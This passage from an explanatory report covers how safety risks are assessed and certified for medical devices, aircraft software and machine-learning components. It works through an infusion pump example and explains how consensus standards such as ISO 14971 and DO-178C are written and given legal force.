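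Nurses would have to replace the small syringe constantly and could make a mistake each time. The label costs almost nothing, but it works only if a busy nurse reads and follows it. The manufacturer chooses the clamp, which cuts P1 a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷. Free flow now causes 0.1 harms a year, or one every ten years.

ISO requires proof that every tube has a clamp, which the design documents can provide, and proof that the clamp closes in time, which requires testing. The manufacturer then has to consider whether the clamp itself could cause harm. Suppose it sticks shut in three infusions per million after a nurse puts the tube back. The patient gets no drug, and if the drug was keeping up the patient's blood pressure, that can be as deadly as an overdose. If one blockage in ten kills or permanently injures the patient, the clamp causes three such harms a year.

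| Hazardous situation | P1 | P2 | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow, no clamp | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Free flow, with clamp | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clamp stuck shut, no alarm | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 3 |
| Clamp stuck shut, with alarm | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The clamp has made the pump much safer overall, but the risk from the blockages it causes still exceeds the criterion. The manufacturer adds a sensor that detects a blocked tube and sounds an alarm. P1 is unchanged because the clamp sticks as often as before. P2 falls to 0.01 because nurses respond sooner. Both risks now meet the criterion. The alarm needs its own assessment, since nurses who hear too many false alarms may stop responding.

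### When a risk is still too high

If the manufacturer could not find a workable way to reduce the three harms a year from blockages, it could carry out a benefit-risk analysis. ISO allows this only for a risk that fails the criterion and that the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce further. Clinical and technical experts judge whether the medical benefit outweighs the residual risk. They count only health benefits, not company profits, and ask whether another treatment would offer the same benefit with less risk.

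One of the guide's examples is the cochlear implant, which gives some deaf people a sense of hearing and has parts that surgeons cannot easily replace. Those parts should last for decades, but manufacturers cannot test them for that long before selling them. Accelerated tests cover some types of failure, and experts have to weigh the remaining uncertainty against the hearing a patient stands to gain. According to the guide, the benefit will justify the uncertainty for some devices but not others.

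### Judging the whole device

Even if each risk is acceptable separately, the manufacturer has to consider them together. The two remaining pump risks can be added, for a total of 0.4 harms a year, because they lead to the same kinds of harm and have comparable estimates. Adding up every risk of a device is rarely possible, because there is no common unit for harms as different as a bruise and a death, and some probabilities are measured while others are guessed or missing.

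ISO leaves the method to the manufacturer, which might compare the pump with similar pumps, look for clusters of risks just inside the limit, or ask experts who did not work on the design. Looking at the whole device can also reveal controls that conflict. The guide describes an X-ray table with two instructions that staff cannot follow at the same time. One is never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, to prevent falls, and the other is to stand behind a screen during the exposure, to protect staff from radiation.

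The manufacturer must also tell users about significant residual risks, so that they and their patients can decide whether to accept them. For a treatment that breaks up kidney stones, this means disclosing that about 10% of patients have blood in their urine or feel pain as the fragments pass, and that about 2% get an infection.

Before the first sale, the manufacturer checks that it has followed the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable and that it has a way to learn from the device's use. The risk management report summarises this review.

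### Learning from use

ISO requires manufacturers to collect information actively instead of only waiting for complaints. They can survey users, study repair records, read the medical literature and follow reports about similar devices. The law separately requires them to report serious adverse events, which the section on compliance and accidents covers.

Suppose hospitals report three deaths from free flow in the pump's first year, when the manufacturer expected 0.1. If that estimate were right, the chance of three or more deaths in a year would be about 1 in 6,500, so the estimate is almost certainly wrong. Perhaps the clamps weaken after cleaning, or nurses have found a way to wedge them open. The manufacturer has to reassess the risk, decide what to do about pumps already in hospitals, and consider warning users while it works on a fix. It also has to find out why its process missed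 the problem and tell top management.

This feedback comes faster than it does for aircraft systems because the device is used so often. At the original P1, ten million infusions a year would produce about 100 free flows. That is enough to check the estimate directly if nurses report the free flows that harm nobody. The maker of an implant that only 200 people receive each year has far less data.

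### Who decides what is acceptable

The pump manufacturer chose its own limit of one death or permanent injury a year. ISO requires objective criteria but lets the manufacturer set the level, as in ISO 31000, so a competitor could choose five a year. The company's policy should consider the law, other standards, the state of the art and the concerns of patients and clinicians. A notified body or the FDA can challenge a criterion it finds too lax.

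Published standards also set some of the numerical limits. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, limits how much current may leak from a device. A manufacturer that meets the limit can treat that risk as acceptable unless evidence, such as reports of injuries, shows otherwise. Common hazards tend to have limits like this, but the manufacturer of a new kind of device may have few to rely on.

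European law is stricter than ISO about when a manufacturer may stop reducing risks. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls for reducing them "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", as quoted in *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on managing the quality of AI systems. ISO's guide offers that wording as one possible policy, but it also lists "as low as reasonably practicable" and allows a policy of leaving negligible risks alone. The 2005 standard for artificial heart valves used the "reasonably practicable" approach, according to ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025).

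*ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that under the European duty, manufacturers should keep adding controls until another one would not reduce the risk further or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. With its clamp and alarm, the pump easily meets the manufacturer's criterion, and under a policy that requires only this, the work could end there. In the EU, the manufacturer should still add a flow sensor if it would prevent half of the remaining harms without making the pump less useful.

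Under the guide, manufacturers may consider cost when a control would make a device too expensive for patients to get, but they may not use it to justify unnecessary risk. Price can also affect the benefit side of the balance, because a pump that no hospital can afford helps no patients. Considering cost is awkward, though, because the phrase "as far as possible" seems to rule it out.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

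An aircraft manufacturer cannot choose its limit for a catastrophic failure condition. This makes the FAA's job simpler, because it only has to judge whether the evidence supports 10⁻⁹ per hour. The disadvantage is that the limit does not depend on the aircraft's benefits. That matters little for airliners, which all do much the same job for passengers who could often travel another way.

Medical devices have no such common purpose. A limit strict enough for a thermometer might keep a heart pump from patients who would die without it, and a limit loose enough for the heart pump would allow far too much risk in a thermometer. Letting the criterion vary solves this problem and also lets the standard of safety rise over time, since ISO expects manufacturers to reconsider a device when safer alternatives appear. A pump that was acceptable in 2015 may not be acceptable now, even if it works as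 well as it did then.

The drawback is that the reviewer has to judge the criterion as well as the evidence, and the company that proposed the criterion has a financial interest in the outcome. Comparison with similar devices helps to discourage companies from proposing lenient criteria, but it is weakest for the first device of its kind, when the estimates are also least certain.

The two systems differ less in their engineering rules. Regulations can require a medical device to remain safe after any single fault, including a software failure, which resembles aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

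### Risk matrices and their critics

Many manufacturers record their estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Colours usually show which cells are acceptable. The guide gives an example with five levels each way:

| Score | Probability of harm | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frequent: 10⁻³ or more | Catastrophic: death |
| 4 | Probable: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Critical: permanent or irreversible injury |
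| 3 | Occasional: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Serious: needs medical or surgical treatment |
| 2 | Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Minor: temporary injury |
| 1 | Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Negligible: inconvenience or brief discomfort |

ISO's example doesn't include the scores, but people often assign them and multiply the probability score by the severity score. A death with a probability of one in two million scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as brief discomfort in one use out of every hundred. The numbers in the first column only show order. Moving from 3 to 4 can mean a tenfold rise in probability, although the score rises by only a third.

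Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a device has two faults, and hospitals use it ten million times a year. Fault A injures 9 patients in every 100,000 uses, who each spend 25 days in hospital. Fault B injures 11 in every 100,000, who each spend 2 days there. Both injuries count as serious. Fault A is "occasional" and scores 9, while fault B is "probable" and scores 12, so the manufacturer would fix B first. But A causes 22,500 days in hospital a year, and B causes 2,200.

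Cox also showed that a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random ones when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, a pattern common in safety work. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and concludes that people should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods.

Julian Talbot (2018), a defender of matrices, accepts many of these limitations but thinks critics overlook how people use them. A matrix helps a group discuss the same risks in the same terms, keeps a workshop on track and directs managers to the most serious problems, and the discussion can be more useful than the rating. In a separate reply, Talbot argues that critics tend to test badly defined matrices in isolation from the information that goes into them. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric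 aircraft that take off vertically, acknowledges the weaknesses but still builds an adapted matrix, because a clear display helps people make decisions.

Talbot's defence is convincing for a meeting that has to sort 200 possible hazards quickly, but much weaker for the decision to accept a risk. Krisper's alternative needs data that a manufacturer may not have, and ISO is right that an invented probability is no better than calling a harm "unlikely". But the pump manufacturer does have usable numbers, and a matrix would lose most of that information, since 10 harms a year and 99 harms a year both fall in the "remote" row.

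A matrix also makes it easy to hide a risk by dividing it up. A hazard with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is "remote", but if the manufacturer lists it as ten separate causes, each at 5 × 10⁻⁷, all ten are "improbable", even though the patient's risk is the same. A reviewer can catch this by using the file's traceability to add up the entries that lead to the same harm.

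## Assuring software and machine-learning components

The elevator's fault tree had a failure rate for each computer, power supply and actuator, but none for the programs running on the computers. Engineers leave out software failure rates because programs do not fail the way physical parts do.

### Why software has no wear-out rate

An actuator fails when a seal wears or a pipe cracks, and across a fleet such failures happen often enough for engineers to count them. Programs don't wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, points out that a software fault is there from the first day and causes trouble only when a particular input reaches it. Suppose the program controlling an aircraft's elevator divides by the difference between two sensor readings. It may run for years before the two readings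 are exactly equal, and then every copy that receives those readings fails in the same way.

A program's failure rate therefore depends on the inputs it receives. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a fault and K inputs arrive every hour, the program fails about p × K times an hour. A flight-control program typically reads its sensors at least ten times a second, or at least 36,000 times an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, fewer than three in every hundred trillion inputs can trigger a fault.

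### The limit on proof by testing

A manufacturer could still try to measure the rate by running the finished program on realistic inputs and waiting. If it fails λ times per hour on average, the chance that it survives t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer needs a failure-free run so long that a program failing at exactly 10⁻⁹ would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

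- e^(−λt) = 0.05
- t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours
- 3 × 10⁹ hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 340,000 years

A single failure during testing raises the required test time to about 4.7 billion hours. Fixing the fault creates a new program, which strictly speaking has no test record.

Running many copies at once does not provide enough operating hours to show that the limit is met, and neither does flying a whole fleet of aircraft. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such a system. Ten copies running for a year without failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 34,000 times the limit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical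 target.

Butler and Finelli also examined possible shortcuts. Testers can record how failures become rarer as they fix bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, and the last bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure.)

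Another idea is to have separate teams write their own versions of the same program, run them side by side and multiply their failure probabilities, as for the elevator's two channels. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

Testing can work for a program that runs rarely. If the program handles one input a day in service and testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. However, someone must still know the correct answer to every test, and a flight-control program cannot run only once a day.

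### Rigour in place of a rate

Regulators instead accept development assurance, which is confidence based on how carefully a team developed and checked the software. For airborne software the usual standard is DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE issued in Europe as ED-12C. It lists objectives the developer must show it has met, such as making every requirement testable and covering it with a test. The number of objectives depends on the severity class of the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

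| Level | Severity | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

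The largest step is from level D to level C, where the developer has to start checking the detailed design and the code as well as the finished program's behaviour. Level A adds only two objectives to level B, but many more of its checks need a second person. No level corresponds to a failure rate, so an engineer cannot enter 10⁻⁹ in the fault tree for level A software.

Medical device makers use IEC 62304, a 2006 standard amended in 2015, which sorts software into three safety classes. Software is class A if its failure cannot lead to unacceptable risk, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. To assign a class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and counts only the risk controls outside it. The program that sets an infusion pump's flow rate is class C, because an overdose can kill. If a separate mechanical limiter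 kept the flow at a harmless rate whatever the program did, the program might be class A.

IEC 62304 requires written requirements and tests of the whole program for all three classes. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on each unit of code, and class C also requires a detailed design for each unit. The standard does not prescribe how much of the code the tests must exercise, so a class C pump program can legally have less of its code tested than a level C cockpit program.

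### Following one requirement

Suppose the elevator's designers add a switch that lets the pilot select channel B by hand. The safety assessment then leads to this requirement: the software shall hand control to channel B if channel A has been out of position for a tenth of a second, or if the pilot selects channel B, provided that channel B is healthy. Under DO-178C, the team would handle this requirement roughly as follows.

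1. Engineers make the requirement detailed enough to program. The software checks channel A every hundredth of a second, so a tenth of a second becomes ten bad readings in a row, and "out of position" becomes more than 2 degrees off.
2. A programmer writes the code and records which requirement it serves: `if ((bad_readings >= 10 || pilot_selects_b) && b_healthy) use_channel_b();`. The symbols `||` and `&&` mean "or" and "and".
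3. Another engineer writes tests from the requirement instead of from the code, so as not to copy the programmer's mistakes.
4. A tool records which parts of the code those tests exercised. This measurement is called structural coverage.

| Test | Ten bad readings | Pilot selects B | B healthy | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Switch |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Stay |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Switch |
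| 4 | Yes | No | No | Stay |

Test 1 executes the whole line, which is enough coverage for level C. Adding test 2 makes the decision evaluate to both true and false, as level B requires. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which each condition is shown to change the result while the others stay the same. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the bad readings, 2 and 3 for the pilot's switch, and 1 and 4 for channel B's health. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of four, and the difference grows quickly as conditions are added.

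Coverage is most useful for finding code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer left in an override from workshop testing that forces a switch to channel B. All four tests would still pass, but the coverage tool would report a condition that had never affected the result. The team would have to delete the override or write a requirement and tests for it.

The records can also be traced in reverse, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find the reason for it. IEC 62304 requires a similar trail from a hazardous situation to the software that could contribute to it, then to the risk control and the test of that control. Neither trail can reveal a missing requirement. If nobody thought to forbid switching channels just before touchdown, there will be no code or test for that rule, and the coverage will show no gap.

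### Whether a careful process makes software safe

None of the 71 objectives measures safety, and a team can meet all of them and still build the wrong thing. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Critics in the 2000s also complained that MC/DC testing was extremely expensive and that studies had not yet established its benefits.

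Defenders of DO-178C point out in reply that airliners have flown with software developed under it and its predecessors since the 1980s, and that they know of no fatal airliner crash that investigators blamed on software failing to meet its requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are consistent with this. The program that pushed the nose down did what Boeing had specified, but the specification let it act on a single faulty sensor.

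In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found that one of its flight-control algorithms could not handle a particular pattern of false readings, spaced 1.2 seconds apart. They knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Those hours are less than 1% of the three billion needed to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so even the service record of a whole aircraft family is too short to confirm that rate for one program.

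The safety record of many programs from many manufacturers is some evidence about the development method they share. But the aircraft also had backup systems and trained pilots, and no comparable fleet has flown with less carefully developed software, so we cannot tell how much any one objective contributes to safety. The record is a good reason to keep the full set of objectives for the kind of software it covers, but a much weaker reason to apply them to software developed differently.

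### Where machine learning breaks the trail

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts the program to fit them, a process called training. In a neural network, training sets numbers called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Collins Aerospace has used machine learning for a cockpit function that recommends a cruising altitude. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the function as a compact neural network that replaces a calculation needing much more computing power. (Cofer works for Collins.)

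An engineer can't trace a requirement such as "recommend the most efficient altitude" down to the individual weights of this network, as they could trace one for the elevator. No engineer chose the weights, and their individual values mean nothing to a human reader, so there is no detailed requirement for any of them. The code that does the multiplying is short and easy to trace, but it would run equally well with weights that produced absurd recommendations. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

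The network is still consistent and treats similar inputs similarly, but it is hard to know how it will behave on inputs that differ from the training examples. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that its data represent them, and tests the network on data not used in training. It must also estimate how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. Engineers then check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained.

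Much of this evidence is statistical, so the limit on testing applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that a network errs on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 independent, representative examples without an error. To show fewer than 1 in a billion, it needs about 3 billion.

### What aviation accepts so far

SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked together since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It will exclude systems that keep learning in operation and systems whose failure would be serious enough to require a level above C. A later issue will cover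 reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Because developers of frontier models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, those models would fall outside the first issue even in a minor role.

The committee presents the level C ceiling as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The ceiling is also near the point where direct testing becomes impractical. A major failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a hundred copies of a component could run the 300,000 hours needed to test for it in four months. A hazardous failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and testing for that would take the same hundred copies 34 years.

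The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a separate report on reinforcement learning with a target of June 2027.

EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, is meant to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA also has a concept paper, a non-binding guide to what it expects. Issue 2 dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) opened a draft of Issue 3 for comment from June to 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with no human present.

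This scope is wider than that of the SAE and EUROCAE standard, but approval remains narrow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only supervised learning completed before deployment, and nothing at levels A or B. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it does not permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Manufacturers have to retrain the model offline and release the new version through a controlled change.

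There is less information on general-purpose systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, quotes EASA as saying that nobody can currently certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost anything. According to the post, the draft would cautiously allow off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be. Under another proposal in the draft, a manufacturer could sometimes use a level one step lower if it shows that its AI makes flying safer overall. This would give benefits some weight, as the rules for medical devices already do.

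The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA requires explanations suited to pilots and to engineers, but where full insight into a model is impossible, it expects additional safety measures instead of ruling the model out. The association's test would exclude most large neural networks, however well they performed.

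The FAA has started from individual applications. Collins's altitude function was an early trial, for which the FAA and the company agreed on the evidence case by case. The function was at level D, and the pilot was free to ignore its recommendation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits initial approvals to learned AI. It sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the June report of a three-year American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

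Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA also objects to the emphasis in the draft of ED-324 on the development process over evaluation of the finished model, and wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. Critics have long made a similar complaint about DO-178C, which the FAA accepts. The FAA has a point, because careful development processes have no service record yet in machine learning. But measurements of the finished model reach the limit of what testing can show well before level A, so a manufacturer will probably need both kinds of evidence, and even both may not be enough for the most critical functions.

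### Machine learning in medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk process device makers already used, was flexible enough to include machine learning. AAMI/BSI 34971, a guide published by AAMI and BSI in 2023, applies it to machine learning step by step. The guide adds hazards that a maker of ordinary software might overlook, such as training data that under-represent some patients, or clinicians who come to trust the output too much. It treats continued learning as a source of risk to manage rather than excluding it. Like ISO 14971, it leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable level of risk. ISO has since begun work on a machine-learning part of its own guide, ISO/TS 24971-2.

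A machine-learning device can improve as more data arrive, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes to a device, the method for making and testing each one, and their effect on the device's benefits and risks. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

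Suppose the pump manufacturer replaces its blocked-tube alarm with a network trained on pressure readings, and wants to retrain it twice a year as hospitals adopt new tubes. Its plan might allow new weights but no new inputs. For every type of tube, each version would have to catch at least as many blockages as the previous one on a reserved set of recordings, with no more false alarms. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. The plan should also provide for fresh recordings, because a manufacturer that keeps adjusting the network until it passes is in effect training on the reserved set.

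The guidance allows automatic updates as well as those that staff release, so in principle a device could learn in use, which aviation does not yet permit. But the changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, if the FDA had cleared the pump's alarm only for adults, the plan could not extend it to newborns. A general-purpose model has no comparably narrow use against which to judge a change.

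## Writing a consensus standard and giving it legal force

Private organisations wrote DO-178C, ISO 14971 and most of the other methods that aircraft and device manufacturers follow. These organisations cannot pass laws, so manufacturers could ignore their documents if regulators did too. For a standard to matter, a committee has to agree on the text, and a public authority has to decide what a manufacturer gains by following it.

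### The rules for the committee

In the United States, the best-known rules for such committees come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. ANSI accredits organisations that write standards, after checking that their procedures are fair, but writes none itself. It also represents the country at ISO and IEC.

Suppose hospitals keep reporting free flow from infusion pumps, and AAMI sets up a committee to write a standard for the clamps on the tubes. The draft requires every clamp to close within one second. The requirements in ANSI (2025) would apply like this:

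| Requirement | What it means for the clamp committee |
|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone with a direct and material interest can take part, such as a small tubing company. AAMI cannot reserve votes for its own members or charge fees that keep people out. |
| Balance | The committee seeks members with different interests. The usual limit for a safety standard is one-third of the seats per interest group, so pump manufacturers could hold 10 seats out of 30. |
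| Lack of dominance | No company or group may use its strength to shut out other views. |
| Response to objections | If the tubing company objects that a fast spring is more likely to stick, the committee must try to resolve the objection and reply in writing with reasons. |
| Appeal | The tubing company can appeal if the committee ignores its objection or breaks its own procedures. |

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. A committee that exceeds the one-third limit has to look for more members but can keep working. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an interested party claims in writing that dominance has occurred. The right of appeal covers procedure, so an appeals panel could make the committee answer the tubing company but would not normally decide whether one second is a safe limit.

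Developers also choose their own voting rule, subject to ANSI's approval. In ANSI's example, more than half of the committee must return a ballot, and two-thirds of those who do not abstain must approve. On a committee of 30, if 16 members return ballots and 4 of them abstain, 8 votes in favour are enough. The committee has to show every member the unresolved objections, and members can then change their votes.

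### Who belongs and who votes

ANSI's *Accredited Standards Developers* (2025) lists AAMI and SAE International as accredited since 1977. It also lists ASTM International, which writes many of the test methods for materials, but not RTCA, which publishes DO-178C.

RTCA used to get its standing from the government. Aviation Week reported that it was an official advisory committee to the FAA from 1976 until the first Trump administration reviewed all such committees. Its charter expired in June 2018. RTCA (2020) said that the FAA would continue to take part and intended to keep accepting its standards. A year after the change, RTCA was still voluntarily following the federal rules on meetings and records, and had published 15 documents supporting six new FAA equipment standards.

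| Body | Who accredits it | Who takes part | Who approves a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International | ANSI | Engineers, who vote as individuals | The technical committee, then SAE's Aerospace Council |
| RTCA | Nobody | Companies, agencies and other organisations | A special committee by consensus, then a programme management committee |
| EUROCAE | Nobody | Organisations, mostly European | A working group by consensus, then EUROCAE's council |
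| AAMI | ANSI | Manufacturers, clinicians, regulators, academics | The technical committee, by ballot |
| ISO and IEC | Nobody | National standards bodies, which nominate experts | The national bodies, with one vote each |

SAE's aerospace programme is by far the largest in its field. SAE Update (2023) counted more than 180 committees and 7,800 active documents. SAE's *Aerospace Council Organization and Operating Procedures* (2015) required members to act as individuals, not as agents of their employers. Each committee's chair classifies members as producers, users or general interest and tries to keep any one class from dominating.

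RTCA starts a committee when the FAA or at least two member companies ask for one. Anyone can attend its plenary meetings, but only members can attend the working groups. RTCA then posts the committee's draft for public comment, normally for at least 30 days. When RTCA works with EUROCAE, as it did on DO-178C, both organisations must accept the text, and each publishes it under its own number.

The United States, like every other country, has one vote at ISO and IEC. For many device standards, AAMI runs the American groups that decide how to cast that vote. It also provides the secretariat, or administrative staff, for several of the international committees. AAMI's work has more than 3,000 participants, according to its *Who Develops Standards*.

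### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC (2026), the two organisations' joint directives, sets out six main stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries on the committee vote on whether to start, and four or five of them must also supply experts | 12-week ballot |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Until its experts agree |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
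| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and can propose changes | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

The ballots and the shortest comment period add up to 38 weeks. Drafting the text and answering comments take up most of the remaining time, since a committee must respond to every comment. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge, gives nine months for the fastest route, which skips some stages, and up to 36 months for the normal one. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

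At the enquiry stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries on the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A negative vote counts only if the country gives technical reasons. Suppose the clamp standard goes to ISO, the 30 countries on the committee vote 21 to 9 in favour, and ten other countries also vote. If all ten approve, 9 of the 40 votes are negative, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. If two of the ten vote against it, the negative share is 27.5% and the draft fails.

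Before that ballot, the committee's chair judges whether members have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The leadership has to hear anyone who keeps objecting and try to resolve their objections, but it can proceed without their agreement. Outside organisations, such as a federation of patient groups, can comment through a formal liaison but have no vote.

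### How ISO 14971 changed between 2007 and 2019

ISO 14971 began in 1998 as ISO 14971-1. According to Hovestadt, ISO intended it as the first of a series before deciding on a single standard. By the second edition, in 2007, the standard had diverged from the European law it grew out of.

The main dispute was about when a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk. Guidance in the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 allowed manufacturers to consider cost, whereas the European directives required them to reduce risks as far as possible. In 2012 the European standards bodies reissued the standard with its main text unchanged but added annexes listing seven differences from the directives, including that the standard allowed manufacturers to disregard negligible risks. A company could therefore follow the standard exactly and still not comply with European law.

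A joint working group of ISO and IEC revised the standard after a review in 2016. National bodies nominated the group's experts, who included manufacturers and regulators, and its convenor worked for Philips, which makes scanners and patient monitors. Countries voted on the enquiry draft between July and October 2018. ISO published the third edition in December 2019, after about three years of work, when the previous edition had been in use for twelve years.

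The working group kept the risk management process almost unchanged. It added a definition of benefit, asked manufacturers to collect information more actively after sale, and moved most of the advice, including the contested passage on cost, into the separate guide. Moving that passage removed the conflict from the standard but left each manufacturer to deal with it, which it can now do by choosing whichever of the guide's policies satisfies the law where it sells.

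The FDA recognised the new edition within weeks and accepted declarations based on the old one for another three years. The European Commission did not list the new edition under the Medical Device Regulation until May 2022, almost a year after that regulation began to apply.

Aviation committees can take longer. SAE and EUROCAE published ARP4754A in December 2010 and its successor, ARP4754B, in December 2023. RTCA usually gives a new committee two years for its first task, but RTCA and EUROCAE spent more than six years on DO-178C.

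Regulators can be slower still. A working group of manufacturers and authorities from both sides of the Atlantic proposed the core of the system safety rule that now applies to airliners. EASA adopted the proposal in October 2003, and the FAA did so in August 2024. For most of those 21 years, American manufacturers worked from a 2002 draft of the FAA's circular, with the agency's agreement in each case. Manufacturers can thus routinely use an agreed method long before it becomes law, if the regulator accepts it.

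### Why American agencies use private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. An agency can write its own if the private standard would be impractical or conflict with the law, but it must explain the decision to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president.

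OMB tells agencies how to apply the act in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. The circular defines a voluntary consensus body by criteria close to ANSI's, including openness, balance, due process and appeal. It does not require ANSI accreditation, so the FAA can use RTCA's standards even though RTCA is not on ANSI's list.

The policy saves the government the cost of writing standards and gives it access to engineers it does not employ. It also spares manufacturers from designing to one specification for the government and another for everyone else. At a workshop reported on by Narayanan and colleagues, officials and industry speakers noted that the US workplace-safety regulator does not try to make its standards novel, so the work of consensus bodies is especially important to it. The policy does not require an agency to accept a standard it considers too weak.

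### Four routes to legal force

Regulators can give a standard anything from mild encouragement to the full force of law.

| Route | Example | Position of a manufacturer that uses another method |
|---|---|---|
| FAA advisory circular | DO-178C for airborne software | Must convince the FAA that its method meets the regulation |
| FDA recognition | ISO 14971 for risk management | Must send the FDA other evidence |
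| Incorporation by reference | ISO 13485 for quality systems | Breaks the law, unless the FDA grants an exception |
| EU harmonised standard | The European edition of ISO 14971 | Must show by other means that it meets the legal requirement |

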